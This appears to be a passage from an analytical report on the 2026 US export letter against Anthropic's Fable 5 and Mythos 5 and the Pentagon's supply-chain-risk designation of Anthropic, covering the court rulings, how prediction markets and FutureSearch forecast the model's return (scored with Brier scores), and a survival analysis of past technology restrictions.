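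The restrictions were legally in force for 18 days. Fable 5's users were without it for 19 days, and the first approved partners were without Mythos 5 for 14. On 1 July Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations that the federal government had approved, so everyone else still had no access to it after the restrictions ended.

### The contract dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the military could do with Claude. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal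 autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

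On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump used a social media post to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he allowed six months for departments that relied on it. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. "This decision is final," he wrote. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

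Talks continued in the meantime. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". No settlement followed, but a forecaster who took "final" literally would have underestimated the chance of one.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon used two statutes with similar purposes and different wording, and each leads to a different court.

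| | Title 10, section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain Act, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | National security systems | Agencies' information technology more widely |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, or otherwise to "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
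| Early ruling | Designation blocked, 26 March | Stay refused, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction 17 days later. It covered the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

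On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted that Anthropic could not enter new defence contracts for the time being.

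The litigation also narrowed the designation. Hegseth's post had threatened any company that did business with both the military and Anthropic. In court, the Justice Department defended a ban that was far narrower for most contractors. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government said that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and that the section 3252 designation did not even stop them from using it under a general licence to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems.

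Even so, more than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with concerns after the announcement, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which was not involved in the dispute. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled that the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and most of the agencies' decisions to drop Claude were unlawful. Michael had set out the government's whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's posts, in which he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the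 Pentagon had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Before the dispute became public, the Pentagon had worked with the same restrictions for two years and praised the product. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment.

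She also found that the Pentagon should have let Anthropic respond before acting, that the company did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to cut all ties with it. Anthropic lost on one argument, that the president had no power at all to give the agencies such an order.

Lin granted a permanent injunction and refused the government's request to pause it for seven days, because the government had complied with her earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm. She distinguished the case from Hesai's, where the errors were only procedural. That distinction fits the pattern of relief in the earlier technology cases.

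In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit found much the same argument persuasive. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision and the dissent

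On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit relied on three facts about Claude:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into the model so that it will not do certain things.
- Those restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks on more than one occasion.
- A recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that it would work when needed.

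Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon therefore had "ample support" for seeing a risk.

Lin had considered some of the same facts and given them little weight. In the episode she discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some prompts, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The disagreement over the operation came from an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The majority deferred more to the Pentagon because the question involved national security. It cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

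The central legal question was whether a supplier must intend harm to be a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argued that Congress passed the 2018 Act to stop hostile states and other bad actors from tampering with technology. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion as based on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

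Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She would have limited the law to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk simply for being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers too restrictive. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and in advance. At the May hearing, Henderson had already called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described a different threat.

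The surrounding words give Henderson's reading some support. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" both describe hostile acts, which suggests that "otherwise manipulate" does too. But the statute also lists extracting data, which needs no malice, and it refers to "any person" where the older law refers to "an adversary". Both readings are therefore plausible, and when a statute is broad, deference can decide the case.

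The courts split partly because the two laws are worded differently, but they also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was responding to the company's refusal to accept an essential contract term, which the First Amendment does not protect. On fair procedure, Lin saw no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards.

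The judges' backgrounds fit the partisan pattern that Zinno found. Trump had appointed two of the three D.C. Circuit judges (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, April 2026), and those two formed the majority.

### Where the designation stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three reversals are weak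 evidence without a count of the petitions the court denied, and appeals courts deny most petitions for rehearing.

A decision to rehear the case would not necessarily free Anthropic from the designation, which has remained in force throughout the litigation because the court refused a stay in April. Anthropic would need either a new stay or a final win. Lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Contractors who stop would extend the designation's effects beyond what the law requires.

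### Why one ended in weeks and the other did not

The Pentagon's designation outlasted a court defeat mainly because it had a second legal basis. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) predicted on 2 March that the designation would not hold up in court. This was right about the designation under section 3252, which a judge blocked within weeks. But the formal determination on 3 March also relied on the 2018 Act, and district judges had no power to block that part. Forecasters should therefore count an order's legal bases before estimating the chance that a court will end it.

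The nature of the complaint is probably the main reason the two sides never settled. The second legal basis does not explain it. Commerce was worried about a specific weakness in a product, and Anthropic could offer monitoring, reporting and cooperation without giving up anything it considered essential. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions it considered central to its purpose. The foreign chatbot blocks show a similar difference between complaints a company can fix and demands it will not accept.

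The two measures also affected different people. The export letter cut off every user of two commercial products, including American organisations that the government wanted to protect. The designation did not affect the public's access, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Removing Claude from military systems was inconvenient, but the 180-day transition spread out the disruption. Officials therefore had much less reason to lift the designation quickly.

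Distrust of Anthropic is a poor explanation, because the government did not apply it consistently. In June, Commerce accepted the company's promises as enough to release two models with serious cyber capabilities. Around the same time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that it could not trust the company to supply a model honestly. The outcomes may differ because different officials made the two decisions, and because the president and defense secretary had publicly committed themselves on one of them. Two cases involving one company are too few to show which factor mattered most.

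### The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would initially limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of government-approved customers. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do before the launch and agreed to let the administration screen users.

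OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected broader availability in the coming weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". The Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to a request it could in principle have refused.

The limits were still in place on 1 July, so this is a censored case with a minimum duration of five days. Because there was no order, the legal duration was zero and there was no official notice of withdrawal to mark the end. The case falls outside the definition of a sudden restriction, although the effect on most customers was the same as if Commerce had sent a letter.

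### From voluntary review to de facto licensing

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced AI models. Developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it. The administration had not finished designing the system when it sent the letter.

The review was still voluntary, but after the events of June, a developer that skipped it knew that Commerce might respond with a letter that could take its product offline the same day. Anthropic's commitments of 30 June covered future models, and OpenAI had accepted government screening of its customers. Neither company had a general legal duty to get permission before a release, but both had given the government influence over who could use their models.

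On 29 September the White House published another AI order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Two weeks later the administration had still not released its framework for AI models to the public. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

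Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission before it sells something. Conner's phrase "de facto" fits if developers feel unable to release a model without the government's approval, even though no published rule requires it. The evidence from June suggests they do. The evidence for the months since is weaker because the framework is unpublished, so it is unclear how often the government has asked a developer to delay or limit a release, or whether any developer has refused. A genuinely voluntary review that developers find useful could look much the same from outside.

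Secrecy also makes the system hard to challenge in court. A company can sue over a letter that cites a statute, as Legion LegalTech did, but it is much less clear what a customer could ask a judge to block when a developer has agreed to a private request. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS instead publish a control setting out the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence, and researchers could date the start and end of each restriction.

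### Did the restriction end or change form?

The table gives the durations of the 2026 measures. The legal duration of each Pentagon measure runs to the August ruling or, if the measure was still in force, to 20 November.

| Measure | Start | Outcome | Legal duration | Effective duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter: Fable 5 | 12 June | Withdrawn 30 June | 18 days | 19 days |
| Export letter: Mythos 5 | 12 June | Withdrawn 30 June | 18 days | 14 days for the first approved partners; longer for others |
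| GPT-5.6 Sol limits | 26 June | In place on 1 July | None | At least 5 days |
| Trump's order to agencies | 27 February | Blocked 26 March; agencies' actions mostly ruled unlawful 27 August | 181 days | At least 27 days at agencies that cut access at once |
| Section 3252 designation | 3 March | Blocked 26 March; ruled unlawful 27 August | 177 days | 23 days, but the other designation continued |
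| 2018 Act designation | 3 March | In force | At least 262 days | At least 262 days for new Pentagon contracts |

The restriction on Fable 5 ended. Commerce no longer required a licence, and users everywhere regained access to the model. The export control on Mythos 5 also ended, but the government still decided who could use the model. Before 30 June, trusted partners needed an exemption from the control, and afterwards customers had to be on a list of government-approved organisations.

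Commerce formally withdrew the letter, but Lutnick's conditions make the outcome closer to a settlement, which can break down. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls, so a new restriction on Anthropic is probably more likely than it would be after an unconditional withdrawal. Some European lawmakers saw a similar risk for Europe, describing Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch".

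On 2 July a forecasting question about public access would have resolved as yes for Fable 5 and no for Mythos 5. If more restrictions now take the form of private requests before a launch, counts of formal orders will miss a growing share of them. The orders that become public will tend to be those where private negotiation failed, and these could last longer than the 18-day order of June 2026.

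## How well forecasters and markets predicted these events

Within two days of Commerce's letter of 12 June 2026, traders on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket were betting on when Claude Fable 5 would return. Each contract pays a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 57 cents implies a 57% chance.

Traders were optimistic at first. Octagon AI (2026), an automated market-analysis site, recorded Kalshi prices on 14 June that implied a 79% chance of a return before 20 June and an 80% chance before 1 July. On 15 June Polymarket traders put the chance of a return by 1 July at 78.5%, according to CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026). A day later the chance was 67% on Polymarket and 58% on Kalshi, according to Briefs' *Traders Bet Anthropic Gets Its AI Model Back By July* (2026). An article Kalshi published about two weeks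 before the deadline put the chance at 57%, rising to 67% for a return before 10 July and 75% before 17 July.

The later prices come mostly from FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026). FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, made its own forecasts of the dispute and compared them with the markets. It gives Polymarket's peak as 73% on 18 June, although the price had been higher three days earlier. The price fell to about 34% by 23 June, and both markets were at about 30% by the evening of 25 June.

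A fall like that is reasonable when a deadline approaches and nobody has announced a deal, but the swings along the way are harder to explain. Struct (2026), a site that lists Polymarket trades, showed 17% at one point on 23 June. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30*, a page on a site that tracks the same markets, showed 65% late on 24 June. The price then halved in a day. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, so the price was further from the truth in the final week than it had been in the first.

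### The Brier score, and the difference between "before" and "by"

The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 57% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.57² = 0.32. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

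The outcome of each contract depended on its exact wording. Kalshi asked whether Anthropic would restore access "before" a listed date. According to Octagon AI, the "before June 20" contract ended at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 19 June. By the same rule, "before July 1" ended at 11:59 p.m. on 30 June. Polymarket asked whether access would return "by" the listed date, with a deadline of 11:59 p.m. on that date. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the return to 1 July, so for that date the answer was no at Kalshi and yes at Polymarket.

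Kalshi traders who bet that the government would back down in June lost even though it did, because Anthropic needed a few more hours to bring the model back. If Kalshi had used "by" in the question's deadline, its 57% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.18 instead of 0.32.

FutureSearch gave a 29% chance of a return "by July 1" and compared it with both markets as though the questions were the same. Read literally, its deadline differs from Kalshi's by one day. The forecast scores 0.50 with the literal deadline, which is twice as bad as always saying 50%, but an excellent 0.08 with Kalshi's.

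Polymarket had another contract on the order itself. According to the rules listed by Struct, it would pay out if the government or Anthropic announced that the directive no longer blocked public access for all foreigners, even if the model was still offline. Commerce met that condition when it withdrew the directive on 30 June. The contract's price had been 47% on 15 June, according to Orrery's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use*.

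The table scores a selection of forecasts by the wording of each question.

| Forecast | Date made | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: access before 20 June | 14 June | 79% | No | 0.62 |
| Kalshi: access before 1 July | Mid-June | 57% | No | 0.32 |
| Kalshi: access before 10 July | Mid-June | 67% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Kalshi: access before 17 July | Mid-June | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
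| Polymarket: access by 1 July | 18 June | 73% | Yes | 0.07 |
| Polymarket: access by 1 July | 23 June | 34% | Yes | 0.44 |
| FutureSearch: US access by 1 July | 23 June | 29% | Yes | 0.50 |
| Polymarket: foreign ban lifted by 30 June | 15 June | 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
| FutureSearch: foreign access by 1 July | 23 June | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |

Other contract terms could also have misled traders. The return of another model, Claude Mythos, also counted under Polymarket's Fable 5 contracts, but only if the public could use the model, so Commerce's exemption of 26 June did not count. A return limited to Americans would have counted, so these contracts did not test whether foreigners would get access.

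### FutureSearch's four motives

FutureSearch assumed that the length of the shutdown depended on why the government had ordered it. Outsiders didn't know the reason, so FutureSearch listed four possible motives and gave each a probability. It then used its own AI forecaster to predict the outcomes under each motive. For the overall forecast, it multiplied each prediction by the probability of the motive and added up the results.

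| Motive | Weight | Median return for US users | Compromise | Quick return, few concessions | Anthropic gives in | Stalemate into 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | 10% | 3 July | 45% | 36% | 8% | 11% |
| Model dangerous in anyone's hands | 8% | 18 September | 49% | 11% | 27% | 13% |
| Worry about foreign access | 30% | 9 July | 54% | 26% | 8% | 12% |
| Political leverage | 52% | 9 July | 49% | 29% | 10% | 12% |
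| Weighted result | | About 10 July | 50% | 27% | 11% | 12% |

For compromise, the sum is 0.10 × 45 + 0.08 × 49 + 0.30 × 54 + 0.52 × 49, or 50%. For the median date, the forecaster has to average the chance of a return by each date, then find the date on which that average reaches 50%. Averaging the four medians would give the wrong answer.

FutureSearch favoured a political motive because rival models could do what had supposedly alarmed officials, yet the government acted only against a company it was already fighting in court. Its main argument against the second motive was that the order barred foreigners but did not restrict American government users. That would be an odd response to a model that was dangerous in anyone's hands, but it would make sense if officials were worried about foreign access. An honest mistake became a less plausible explanation after a senator relayed a claim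 that Mythos had broken into almost all of the National Security Agency's classified test systems within hours, because officials might then have had a better reason for alarm than the one they gave.

These arguments are sensible, but they made little difference to the main forecast. FutureSearch gave politics and foreign access 82% of the weight between them and the same median date, so swapping their weights would have barely changed when Fable 5 was expected back. Compromise was the most likely ending under all four motives. Only the second motive changed the timing much, and it had the smallest weight.

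On 18 June, FutureSearch published a median forecast of 12 July for a return to US users. Two days later it moved the median to 7 July, after President Trump said in the interim that Anthropic was no longer a security threat. On 23 June it changed the median to 9 July, because Trump's friendly remarks had not led to a deal and the claim about the classified tests had become public.

FutureSearch (2026) also asked its forecaster the question directly, without going through the motives. This direct forecast had a median of 2 July and gave a 90% chance of a return by 28 August. Its median was one day off, and it did better than the four-motive version in this case. FutureSearch had given the four-motive version more weight because it thought the direct forecast assumed an agreement that had not been reached.

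### What FutureSearch got right and wrong

After the return, FutureSearch judged that it had done well on three of its four main forecasts. It counted the timing as close, since 9 July was only eight days late. It had also expected Mythos 5 to stay restricted to vetted organisations, which it did, and had expected a negotiated compromise.

The third call deserves only partial credit. FutureSearch described a compromise in which Fable 5 would return for Americans, with identity checks, while foreigners waited. Instead, Commerce withdrew the whole letter in return for Anthropic's promises and a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. One could reasonably count that outcome as "quick return, few concessions", to which FutureSearch gave a 27% probability.

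The fourth forecast was the clear miss, as FutureSearch acknowledges. It gave foreign users a 5% chance of access by 1 July, with a median date in spring 2027, but they got Fable 5 back on the same day as everyone else. FutureSearch had reasoned that Anthropic could restore American access by checking nationality, whereas foreign access required the government to give way on the order. FutureSearch read the order correctly but gave too little weight to the possibility that Commerce would withdraw it, as it had withdrawn its letters on chip-design software a year earlier.

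FutureSearch made its forecasts separately, and they put foreigners last under all four motives. FutureSearch found this reassuring, but the agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would have been, because the same AI forecaster produced all the forecasts and they shared an assumption about how the dispute would end.

FutureSearch made a second error that its grading left out. It correctly predicted that vetted organisations would be the ones to regain Mythos 5, but its median date of December 2026 was more than five months too late. The first of them regained it on 26 June, three days after the forecast and before anybody had Fable 5 back.

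At least one forecast cannot be scored fairly. FutureSearch gave a 40% chance that American access would return without Anthropic fully meeting the White House's demands, which included safeguards that were nearly "jailbreak-proof", meaning that users could hardly ever get around them. Anthropic did not meet that standard and says that probably nobody can, which points to a resolution of yes. But the question would also resolve as no if access waited for a broader deal, and there was a deal. The forecast scores 0.36 if the answer is yes and 0.16 if it is no.

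### Forecasts due at the end of 2026 and later

Several of FutureSearch's June forecasts run to 31 December 2026:

- **A court blocks, narrows or strikes down the June letter: 14%.** This will almost certainly resolve as no, because Commerce withdrew the letter. FutureSearch had expected a settlement to make any lawsuit pointless, which is roughly what happened.
- **Another leading AI laboratory receives a comparable order: 12%.** The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not count, because there was no order. FutureSearch's figures rise to 20% by mid-2027 and 30% by the end of that year, a hazard of roughly 10% every six months.
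- **The government sets up a binding licensing or pre-release system: 27%.** Official policy was still voluntary in FutureSearch's most recent assessment. The unpublished framework that critics call de facto licensing would be a hard case to settle.
- **Anthropic formally challenges the letter: about 45%.** Most of this was for a precautionary administrative appeal with a deadline around 27 July, and the withdrawal removed the reason to file one.

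If all four resolve as no, the first two will score about 0.02 and 0.01. Anyone who had answered 10% to both would score 0.01 on each. A forecaster can get a good average score by predicting that rare events won't happen, so these results would be weak evidence of FutureSearch's skill.

In early July, Polymarket traders gave a 31% chance that the government would remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026, according to Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026*.

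A later forecast by FutureSearch gives a 92% chance that an Anthropic model of the Mythos class, which includes Fable, will be commercially available on 21 May 2027. Most of the remaining 8% is a 5–6% risk that a government restriction will be in force that day. If restrictions last 18 days, as the June one did, there would have to be about one a year for any given day to have a 5% chance of falling inside one. So FutureSearch either expects such orders nearly every year or expects the next one to last much longer. The 5–6% estimate may also be too high, particularly because a service limited to Americans would count as commercially available.

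### Thin markets and inside information

Market prices are less informative when little money has been traded. On 24 June, Polymarket's contracts implied a 41% chance of a return by 30 June and a 65% chance by 1 July. Only $40 had ever been traded on the 30 June contract, so the gap is weak evidence that traders considered 1 July itself a likely date. The first 14 trades on the foreign-access contract totaled $306, and the chances they implied ranged from 20% to 55% within a few hours.

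Counting trades doesn't help much either. On 23 June, the 25 most recent trades in Polymarket's 31 July contract were all between two accounts passing a position worth about a dollar back and forth. Their price implied a 55% chance of a return by the end of July. A day later, the contract's price implied a 91% chance. The main 1 July contract was far more active, with $584,000 traded by 23 June, so its price deserves more attention.

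People with inside information can also bet on these markets. Officials at Commerce and staff at Anthropic knew how the talks were going and could have profited from trading. Kalshi's rules bar anyone with important non-public information from trading on these contracts, but such rules are hard to enforce. In April 2026 US authorities charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on Polymarket, according to Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026). One law professor estimates that insiders have made a total of $143 million on Polymarket, according to NPR's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026).

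The best statistical evidence concerns military questions. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined 435,672 settled markets and found that long-odds bets, which should usually lose, won 52% of the time in markets on military and defence matters. In the last twelve hours before these markets closed, more of the long-odds bets won than lost. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*, a follow-up found that other traders, some of them automated, copied some suspiciously successful accounts. ACDC accepts that luck may explain part of the pattern.

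Insider trading is unfair to other traders, but it makes prices more accurate for forecasters. The jump on 24 June came two days before Commerce's partial exemption, so a leak is possible, but the price fell back before the exemption arrived, and a few large orders could have caused the same movement. On 30 June, a new Polymarket contract on whether access would return by 3 July was trading at about 24%, judging by the price changes in Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3*. Access returned the next day. A new contract's price may not be meaningful, but if many traders had known that access was about to return, somebody would surely have bought the contract.

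### How much one event can show about skill

Nearly all of the nine scores in the first table depend on a single decision by Commerce, so they are not nine independent pieces of evidence. If officials had taken two more weeks to decide, most of the bad scores would have been good and most of the good ones bad.

Comparisons also need forecasts from the same day. Polymarket's 73% on 18 June scores better than FutureSearch's 29% on 23 June, but FutureSearch had seen five more days pass without a deal. On 23 June the market was at 34%, and when two forecasts are that close, one outcome is almost no evidence of which forecaster is better. FutureSearch noted that the markets had come down to its number by 25 June. Both may have been right on the evidence available then, since events with a 30% chance often happen.

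The foreign-access forecast is more informative. The market had given a 47% chance that the government would lift the ban by 30 June, whereas FutureSearch gave a 5% chance that foreigners would regain access a day later. The market therefore gave the outcome about nine times the probability that FutureSearch did. The dates and wording differ, and the market was tiny, but this is decent evidence that FutureSearch was overconfident on that question. It is weak evidence about FutureSearch's forecasting in general, since anyone who makes dozens of forecasts should expect a few 5% events to occur.

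Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, and one forecaster always says 60%, the best possible answer, while another always says 50%. Their average Brier scores will be 0.24 and 0.25. The worse forecaster has a 40% chance of getting the better score on any single event, and by a rough calculation, telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take almost 400 independent events. If the true rate were 80% and the better forecaster always said 80% while the other still said 50%, about 30 events would be enough. Sudden restrictions on AI models are much too rare for either test, so a forecaster's record on other subjects is a better guide to whom to trust.

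Base rates would not have beaten the markets here. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and none of the six earlier episodes of US export restrictions ended that quickly. A forecaster who relied on them and gave a 10% chance of a return by 1 July would have scored 0.81. Five of the 14 foreign blocks on apps and chatbots ended within 19 days, and a forecast of 36% based on those would have scored 0.41. In mid-June the traders were more optimistic than either record suggested, perhaps because they saw how many Americans, including government users, wanted the models back. They may also just have been lucky, since the same optimism led them to give a 79% chance of a return before 20 June, which did not happen.

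## Turning the record into a forecast

A forecaster can start with how long earlier restrictions lasted and adjust from there. Most of the public forecasts from June 2026 started instead with a judgement about the government's motives. There are too few US export letters or foreign app blocks to use either group alone, so the calculations below combine them into one list of 23.

### Which restrictions count

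Each entry in the pool meets four conditions:

- An executive body issued a binding order against a named technology, product or supplier, or a list of them.
- The order took effect within 30 days of its announcement.
- Public evidence dates its start at least to the month.
- Orders that one government issued in one dispute count as one entry, which stays open until the last of them ends.

An entry ends when the government lifts or suspends the order, or promises to license the sales the order had stopped. It also ends when a court blocks the order, the order expires, or a broader rule replaces it. The data run to 30 November 2026.

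| Restriction | Days | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal: 26 platforms (2025) | 4 | Lifted |
| Philippines: Grok | 5 | Lifted |
| Iraq: Telegram | 7 | Lifted |
| Pakistan: TikTok (2020) | 10 | Lifted |
| US: remote access to chips and sales to five countries (2026) | 11 | In force |
| Malaysia: Grok | 12 | Lifted |
| US: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 | Lifted |
| Indonesia: Grok | 22 | Lifted |
| Italy: ChatGPT | 28 | Lifted |
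| US: chip-design software and related letters (2025) | 40 | Lifted |
| US: Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips (2022) | 42 | Replaced |
| US: affiliates rule (2025) | 42 | Suspended |
| US: TSMC (2024) | 66 | Replaced |
| US: Nvidia's H20 chip (2025) | 96 | Licences promised |
| Pakistan: TikTok (2021) | About 120 | Lifted |
| Nigeria: Twitter | 223 | Lifted |
| US: toolmakers' sales to Hua Hong (2026) | About 229 | No known end |
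| US: Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | 262 | In force on 20 November |
| Nepal: TikTok | 283 | Lifted |
| Pakistan: X | 445 | Lifted |
| Italy: DeepSeek | 669 | No known end |
| US: Tornado Cash | 956 | Lifted |
| India: TikTok and 58 other apps | 2,345 | In force |

Counting each dispute once affects two cases. The entry for chip-design software lasts 40 days because it starts on 23 May 2025, the date China Daily (2025) gives for Siemens's letter, even though Synopsys's letter came later. The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic become one entry, which is still open even though a judge blocked one designation after 23 days.

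The H20 entry is debatable. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025), US officials said in July 2025 that they would lift the controls as part of an agreement with China. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) puts the approval in August, and the licence requirement stayed in place. Moving the end date to August would not change the main results below.

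The conditions exclude the 2020 bans on WeChat and TikTok, which had a 45-day delay and never took effect. They also exclude the 2024 TikTok law, because Congress passed it, and DeepSeek's suspension in South Korea, because it followed a recommendation. Two other groups meet the conditions but are left out because they would distort the results. The Pentagon has listed 188 Chinese companies, but most of the listings with a well-documented history ended up in court. The very long blocks on social media in China, Russia, Myanmar and Iran come from governments with unusually tight control of the internet. The effect of adding some of these cases back appears below.

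### The survival curve

The standard way to handle entries that are still open is the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain that it multiplies together the chances of getting through each successive interval. Each time something ends, the calculation is:

new share in force = old share × (1 − number ending that day ÷ number still under observation)

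One of the 23 restrictions ended on day 4, which leaves 22/23, or 95.7%, still in force. By day 10 the share is 19/23, or 82.6%. The November 2026 chip rule was 11 days old when the data stopped, so it drops out of the calculation without lowering the share. One of the remaining 18 restrictions ended on day 12, so the share falls to 82.6% × 17/18 = 78.0%.

| Day | Under observation | Ended | Share still in force |
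|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 1 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 22 | 1 | 91.3% |
| 7 | 21 | 1 | 87.0% |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 82.6% |
| 12 | 18 | 1 | 78.0% |
| 18 | 17 | 1 | 73.4% |
| 22 | 16 | 1 | 68.8% |
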